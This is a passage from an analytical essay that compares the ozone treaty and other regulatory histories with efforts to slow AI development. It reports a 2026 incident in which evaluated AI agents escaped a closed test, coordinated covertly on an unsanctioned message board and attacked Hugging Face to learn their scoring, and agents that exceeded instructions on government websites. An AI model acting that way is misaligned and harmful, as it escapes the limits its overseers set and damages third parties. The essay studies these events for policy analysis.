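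A senior executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told the US Senate that the idea that they damaged the ozone layer was "purely speculative". His doubt may have been sincere, because nobody had yet observed the damage, whereas Midgley's own research contradicted his claim about alternatives to lead. But the industry also campaigned aggressively to discredit the hypothesis, and argued that waiting another year would do no harm.

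American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before there was proof that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, though this was a small sacrifice. In 1978 the EPA banned most CFC sprays. European governments refused to do the same. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of the gases.

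In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. DuPont announced its support for international limits the following year. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear but thinks public relations probably mattered, along with the modest profits from CFCs and the chance to sell replacements. DuPont also warned that an agreement had to be broad, or production would move to countries outside it. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty that would create a market for them, in which case the companies' commercial interest coincided with the public interest.

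Ministers and officials from more than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987, 13 years after scientists first hypothesised that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent and the Europeans a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998, and three years later agreed to phase CFCs out completely. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95 percent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about the 2060s.

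### Why the treaty held

The EPA's estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars, show why the United States pushed so hard. Sunstein takes them from a book by Scott Barrett, the economist behind the threshold experiments.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the United States** | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| **Cost to the United States** | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
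| **Ozone lost by 2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **Ozone lost by 2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost. It therefore had no reason to cheat, and Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. But because other countries' emissions were growing, acting alone would only have delayed the damage by several decades, and by 2100 the ozone layer would have been in almost the same state as with no controls. Having all other countries take part was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans.

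These benefit estimates may be much too high. Using a Canadian study, Sunstein estimates worldwide benefits of about $1.1 trillion up to 2060, against $235 billion in costs. That benefit is less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, largely because the EPA counted deaths until 2165 and gave distant ones a lot of weight. But even a twentieth of the benefit the EPA expected if the United States acted alone would have been more than three times the cost. More recently, the EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

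Other countries had less to gain. Poorer ones wanted cheap refrigerators, and skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* finds that developing countries bore the greatest costs of the treaty, and that CFC production would have tripled in fifty years without it. The negotiators let these countries increase their CFC use for ten years before cutting it. Richer countries also set up a fund to help pay for the change, starting with $400 million. That was less than 0.02% of what the EPA estimated Americans would gain from other countries' cooperation.

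The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Barrett puts more weight on this than Sunstein does, because it kept production from moving abroad. The restriction also gave countries more reason to join as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out, and would lose 10 if it could not trade with anyone. It stays out if 30 percent of its trade is with members, because it loses only 3, but joins if the share is 50 percent, because it then loses 5. Once members account for more than 40 percent of their trade, the remaining countries have a reason to join, and each one that does increases what the others lose by staying out. The treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it, so a small group of early members did not have to bear its costs alone.

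Sunstein and Barrett are each right about different countries. The United States would have acted anyway, but others needed payments, the threat of losing trade, or assurance that their competitors would face the same rules.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so trade restrictions could be even more powerful for AI than they were for CFCs. But countries could escape the ozone treaty's restrictions by joining it, whereas China has no agreement it could join to end the American chip controls. The controls may slow China's AI development, but they don't reward China for choosing to slow down. Slowing AI would also require a much greater sacrifice. Giving up CFCs cost the United States $21 billion, but Americans could still have refrigerators. To slow AI, the leading countries would have to postpone what many of them expect to be their main source of growth and military power.

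### The three cases compared with AI

| | Leaded petrol | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gained** | Ethyl's owners, and drivers | States that had the bomb | Producers, and users of cheap cooling | Developers, investors, users and leading states |
| **Who was harmed or in danger** | Refinery workers, then the public, especially children | Everyone, including the owners | Everyone, especially people with light skin | Potentially everyone |
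| **How visible the harm was** | Obvious in workers, hidden in the public for decades | Obvious from 1945 | Hidden until scientists measured it | Small incidents are visible, a catastrophe is not |
| **Who had to agree** | One government at a time | Two governments at first | A few producing countries, then nearly all | A few companies and at least two governments |
| **Was there a substitute?** | Yes, from the start | None that offered the same power | Within reach by 1986 | Only in part, such as less capable models |
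| **From warning to first major limit** | About 50 years | 26 years | 4 years in the United States, 13 worldwide | No limit on development yet |

Having a substitute did not guarantee a quick response. Refiners could have used alcohol instead of lead from the beginning, yet the response to leaded petrol took longest. Alcohol would have earned Ethyl's owners much less than their own additive, whereas DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. So it matters whether the companies that profit from a danger can also profit from fixing it. AI developers can sell safer models, but they have no obvious way to earn more by building them slowly.

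AI combines the features that made each of these three problems hardest to deal with. It is more profitable than leaded petrol and, like nuclear weapons, it has military uses. The ozone case is somewhat encouraging because countries agreed on a treaty before the damage to people's health was clear, although scientists had already measured the hole over Antarctica by then.

### Do such lists pick only the neglected warnings?

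Nobody can learn how often warnings are false by studying only ignored warnings that came true. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, is the best-known collection of such cases. The first volume, from 2001, contained 14 case studies, including ones on asbestos and CFCs. According to the agency's records, the volume's editors admitted that all 14 were "false negatives", dangers that governments had treated as harmless, and that most of the authors had been involved in the subjects they wrote about. They invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution but found none suitable.

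In the preface, the editors judged that a lack of political will had mattered more than a lack of trusted information. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes this passage. Their conclusion partly reflects how they chose the cases, because if every case has an early warning, somebody had the information every time. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* has the opposite selection problem, since it covers only warnings it considers unfounded.

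The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to fill the gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and accepted only four as such. The four were a vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

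Hansen and Tickner's count depends heavily on their definition of a false alarm, which requires that regulators acted and that scientists later had "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in an article for Cambridge Network that both the threshold and the sorting of cases were subjective. It wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine unsettled. They accepted that the vaccine does not cause autism, but left the case out because no regulator had restricted it. The omission still shows the weakness of the count, which misses false alarms that do harm without any government acting on them. This one led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

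The 88 cases came from lists of alleged overreactions, not from a list of all warnings, so the four false alarms among them do not show that 5 percent of warnings are false. The number of false alarms could also rise to nearly 20 if half of the unsettled cases prove harmless.

A fairer test uses a list compiled before the outcomes were clear. The sociologist Allan Mazur assessed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology, which an earlier researcher had collected by 1977. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. That means 58 percent were valid, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 75 percent. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners, and the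 amount of publicity made no difference.

Even Mazur's list includes only warnings that became public controversies, and none of them was about human extinction, so we can't use it to estimate the probability that warnings about AI are right. But it counts against assuming that every warning will prove right, as the one about leaded petrol did, and against dismissing a warning because earlier ones were wrong.

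Acting on a false alarm can also be a reasonable decision that turned out badly. In 1976 an American soldier died of a flu strain resembling the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, and some died as a result. The epidemic never came. But the milder flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, and ignoring its side effects, the money was well spent as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 percent.

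One of the government's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease began to spread. That would have avoided most of the harm from the false alarm. But his colleagues thought distribution would take so long that people would die waiting.

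## Whether a warning incident brings rivals to act together

The adviser who wanted to store the flu vaccine was counting on the first outbreaks to show whether people needed it. Some people who work on AI risk have similarly hoped that a warning incident, a limited failure, would reveal a danger before it did its full harm. That hope had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems.

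### What a warning could change

An incident can persuade each developer that the danger is greater than it thought. Perhaps more importantly, it can also let each developer know that its rivals have seen the same thing.

In the assurance game described earlier, each developer that races adds an expected loss of *x* to both, and a developer does better by slowing if the chance that its rival will slow is above 2 − *x*. Suppose both developers put *x* at 1.2 and each thinks the other is 60 percent likely to slow. The threshold is 80 percent, so both race. If an incident raises both estimates of *x* to 1.5, the threshold falls to 50 percent and both slow. But if only one developer, A, learns of the danger, the other, B, still has a threshold of 80 percent and races. A can work this out, so it races too, despite its higher estimate of *x*.

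Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, described this second effect in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He drew on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. When people were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to react, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and he expected no such signal for AI.

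Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and written about AI safety, argued in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022) that good evidence of danger could help persuade companies and governments to be cautious.

### Why a warning might fail

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI, doubted in 2024 that a company would stop using a model even after catching it trying to escape. He imagined people at the company arguing that the evidence was unclear and that competitors would carry on anyway.

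Rivals can also blame an incident on one company's mistakes. Suppose people think it equally likely that all developers face a common danger and that only one company is careless. If a break-in is 60 percent likely in the first case and 30 percent likely in the second, one break-in raises the chance of a common danger from 50 to only 67 percent. A similar break-in at another company would be much stronger evidence. If it is 60 percent likely when the danger is common and 10 percent likely when it is not, the chance rises from 67 to 92 percent.

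An incident that does little harm may reassure people. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss often took more risk afterwards, because they saw the near miss as a success.

Finally, an incident that shows AI's danger also shows its power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would respond to this power by starting its own project to beat China. RAND's model shows how a frightening incident could leave a race unchanged. With the numbers used earlier, two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost of acceleration is 20, but not when it is 30, because the threshold is 24. If an incident raises the cost to 30 but also convinces both governments that the winner's prize is 150 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 39, so they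 still race even though they are more afraid than before.

### What past disasters did to policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress passed a law on oil spills within 17 months, ending a deadlock of about 15 years. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 drew just as much attention, but the two sides of the nuclear power debate were already polarised, and each found support for its own view in the accident. John Kingdon, another political scientist, had argued in 1984 that events open a "policy window" that soon closes, so advocates need a worked-out proposal before it opens.

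Governments can act together quickly when little is required of them. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted conventions on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and on helping after one. They took until 1994 to agree a convention on the safety of the plants themselves, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties. Judging by this record, an AI incident should lead to agreement on sharing information long before any agreement to limit development.

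### July to September: the attack and the first responses

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They based their case on the prospect that AI would soon automate AI research, not on an accident. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

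That month OpenAI also disclosed that agents had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

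Anthropic and Meta then disclosed hacks by their own models, which weakened the explanation that OpenAI was simply careless but did not rule it out. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's models had slipped out of a closed test. In the other cases, someone had given the models internet access, on purpose or by accident. Amodei rejected the excuse anyway, writing that every frontier company should act as if the attack "had happened to them".

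OpenAI was the first to slow down. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning, which lasted two weeks for its Astra models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause, one of which was the attack. The other was early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires slower development at that level, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. So OpenAI may have paused partly because of a rule it had written in advance. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

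In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim. Agreement from a senior colleague who still works there makes the warning much harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance.

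### The September essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Even he gave the attack on Hugging Face as only one of two reasons for changing his mind. The other was the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors.

The first part of Amodei's plan, which Anthropic adopted at once, was embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

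Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considered a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

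Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced support within a day. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. The common-knowledge theory predicts this response. Each chief executive had probably suspected for some time that the others were worried, and now each could admit to being worried without looking weak. But none of them had to give anything up to voice support. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and pointed out that AI shares fell that week.

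David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for government. This is a harsh test of their sincerity. In Gan's model, a company that slows alone gives up nearly all its chance of winning, so it might sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow alone. Sacks had a better point about smaller steps, which a company can take alone without losing so much. Altman conceded this when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

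### OpenAI's second halt and the White House accord

On September 25, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again.

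Three days later OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems as saying that the model, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, "didn't quite meet the bar". But *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (Le Recul, 2026) reports that the company put a different new model online four days after the halt. A halt in training does not hold back models that have already finished training, so a customer would hardly have noticed the pause.

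The White House accord followed on September 29, about ten weeks after the attack became public. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers, all voluntary: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

The accord is a single page that refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu takes to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Rivals can sign a text more easily when each can interpret it to fit its own policy, but then it is hard to tell from their signatures what they agree on. Like the Chernobyl conventions, the accord came quickly and left the hardest question for later.

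### The announcements of November 30

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by then. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

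If that is right, it is the best evidence so far that one company's accident can change another's behaviour. OpenAI stopped after its own agents misbehaved, which any company might do to protect itself. Anthropic stopped without a new failure of its own, as Amodei had said every company should. But he had also been worried about the speed of progress, and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents earlier in the year, so it may have stopped partly for other reasons.

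Six weeks is a long delay compared with the gaps between companies. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, it has risked almost half its lead. It has risked 12 to 23 percent of a lead over China of 6 to 12 months.

The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Only pretraining stopped, but even if all work had stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would bring 77 percent more progress than a full year at the old pace.

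Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This will probably slow research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster, they lose less than three days of work by waiting, or about 11 days a year with four such models. The rule is more valuable as a precedent, since a regulator could later lengthen the period or apply it to every developer.

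Later that day Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone independent does.

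### Cost, dependence on rivals and checking

| Step | What it cost | Did it depend on rivals? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' statement, July** | Little | No | The signatures, yes |
| **OpenAI's slowdown, August** | Weeks of training | No | Hardly |
| **Coxon's resignation** | His job | No | The resignation, but not the forecast |
| **Amodei's embedded evaluators** | Some secrecy and control | No | Yes, if the evaluators may publish |
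| **Amodei's joint speed limits** | Nothing yet | Yes | Not until there is a limit |
| **Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis** | Little | Yes, for a joint slowdown | Only the words |
| **Sacks's challenge** | Nothing to him | It asked companies not to wait for a law | Only by what companies did next |
| **OpenAI's halt and postponed release, September** | Training time and perhaps sales | No | The release, but hardly the halt |
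| **White House accord** | Audits and oversight, but no lost speed | Six rivals signed together | In part, through the audits |
| **Anthropic's training delay, November** | At least six weeks of pretraining | No | Only with inside access |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Probably a few days per model | No | Only with inside access |

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back while rivals carried on, so competition does not make it impossible for a company to show restraint alone. The joint steps taken so far have not slowed any company's work, and a warning incident has yet to produce joint restraint. The games also predict that restraint by one developer will be brief, since it loses more with every week that its rivals keep going.

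The most costly steps, such as slowing or pausing training, are also the hardest to check. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked when its first slowdown had begun. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

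Embedded evaluators could compare the company's training schedule from before the decision with what its computers did afterwards, which would be better than waiting for a whistleblower. Amodei says such evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, so someone may soon be able to make that comparison. That would give a rival a reason, which it now lacks, to trust the next pause.

### What stood in the way

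Companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that it set a record on an index of many benchmarks and beat the earlier trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and it roughly tied that record. By early December the companies had no shared limit on the pace of development.

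Antitrust law is one reason rivals might not act together after a warning incident. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits. Safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

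The law lets a company slow down by itself and announce it, and a rival that sees the announcement can decide to follow. Competitors can lobby together for a law that limits them all, and Congress can exempt a particular kind of agreement. Altman is right that a company needs no exemption for its own precautions. Amodei is also right that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", because companies cannot safely promise each other to develop more slowly, with penalties for cheating, which is the only promise that would work in a prisoner's dilemma.

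So they need the government, but the president opposed new restrictions. Days before the accord, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop the country's progress because it was leading China. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown. The policy window may still stay open longer than Kingdon would expect, because new incidents kept occurring and the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI development.

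### A real start, publicity or an attempt to shape regulation

If the companies have really begun to slow down, their restraint should continue even when it hurts their business. Anthropic would extend its delay if security was not ready in January, the evaluators would publish findings that embarrass the companies hosting them, and both companies would support a law that binds them. OpenAI's second halt is consistent with this, because the company could have pointed to its first halt instead of stopping again.

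If the steps are meant for publicity, we would expect them to require little sacrifice, be hard to check and end on schedule, and several fit that description. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks the head of a leading laboratory for worrying about a speed that he helps to set. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week delay, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do it much harm. A single day's price can move for other reasons, and a step that requires little sacrifice may still make people safer. But the rise makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a real loss.

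A company that wanted to shape regulation for its own benefit would ask for rules that burden smaller rivals, override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for the opposite of the last two. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he says complying with it should not shield a company from liability. This counts heavily against the crudest version of the charge that he wants regulation to benefit his own company. A subtler form of self-interest is still possible, since a leading company may gain from rules that fit the way it already works.

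A company can also be sincere and still do harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws, but objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to raise the industry's standards. Rivals then copy its speed as well as its standards, which he thinks are still far too low. He argues that Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place.

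What happens in January will help show which of these readings is right. If Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule and nobody outside the company can say which safeguards improved, the delay will look more like publicity. If its evaluators confirm that it met a standard it had written down beforehand, the delay will look more like a real start. The strongest evidence of a real start would be a longer delay while OpenAI or Google released a better model.
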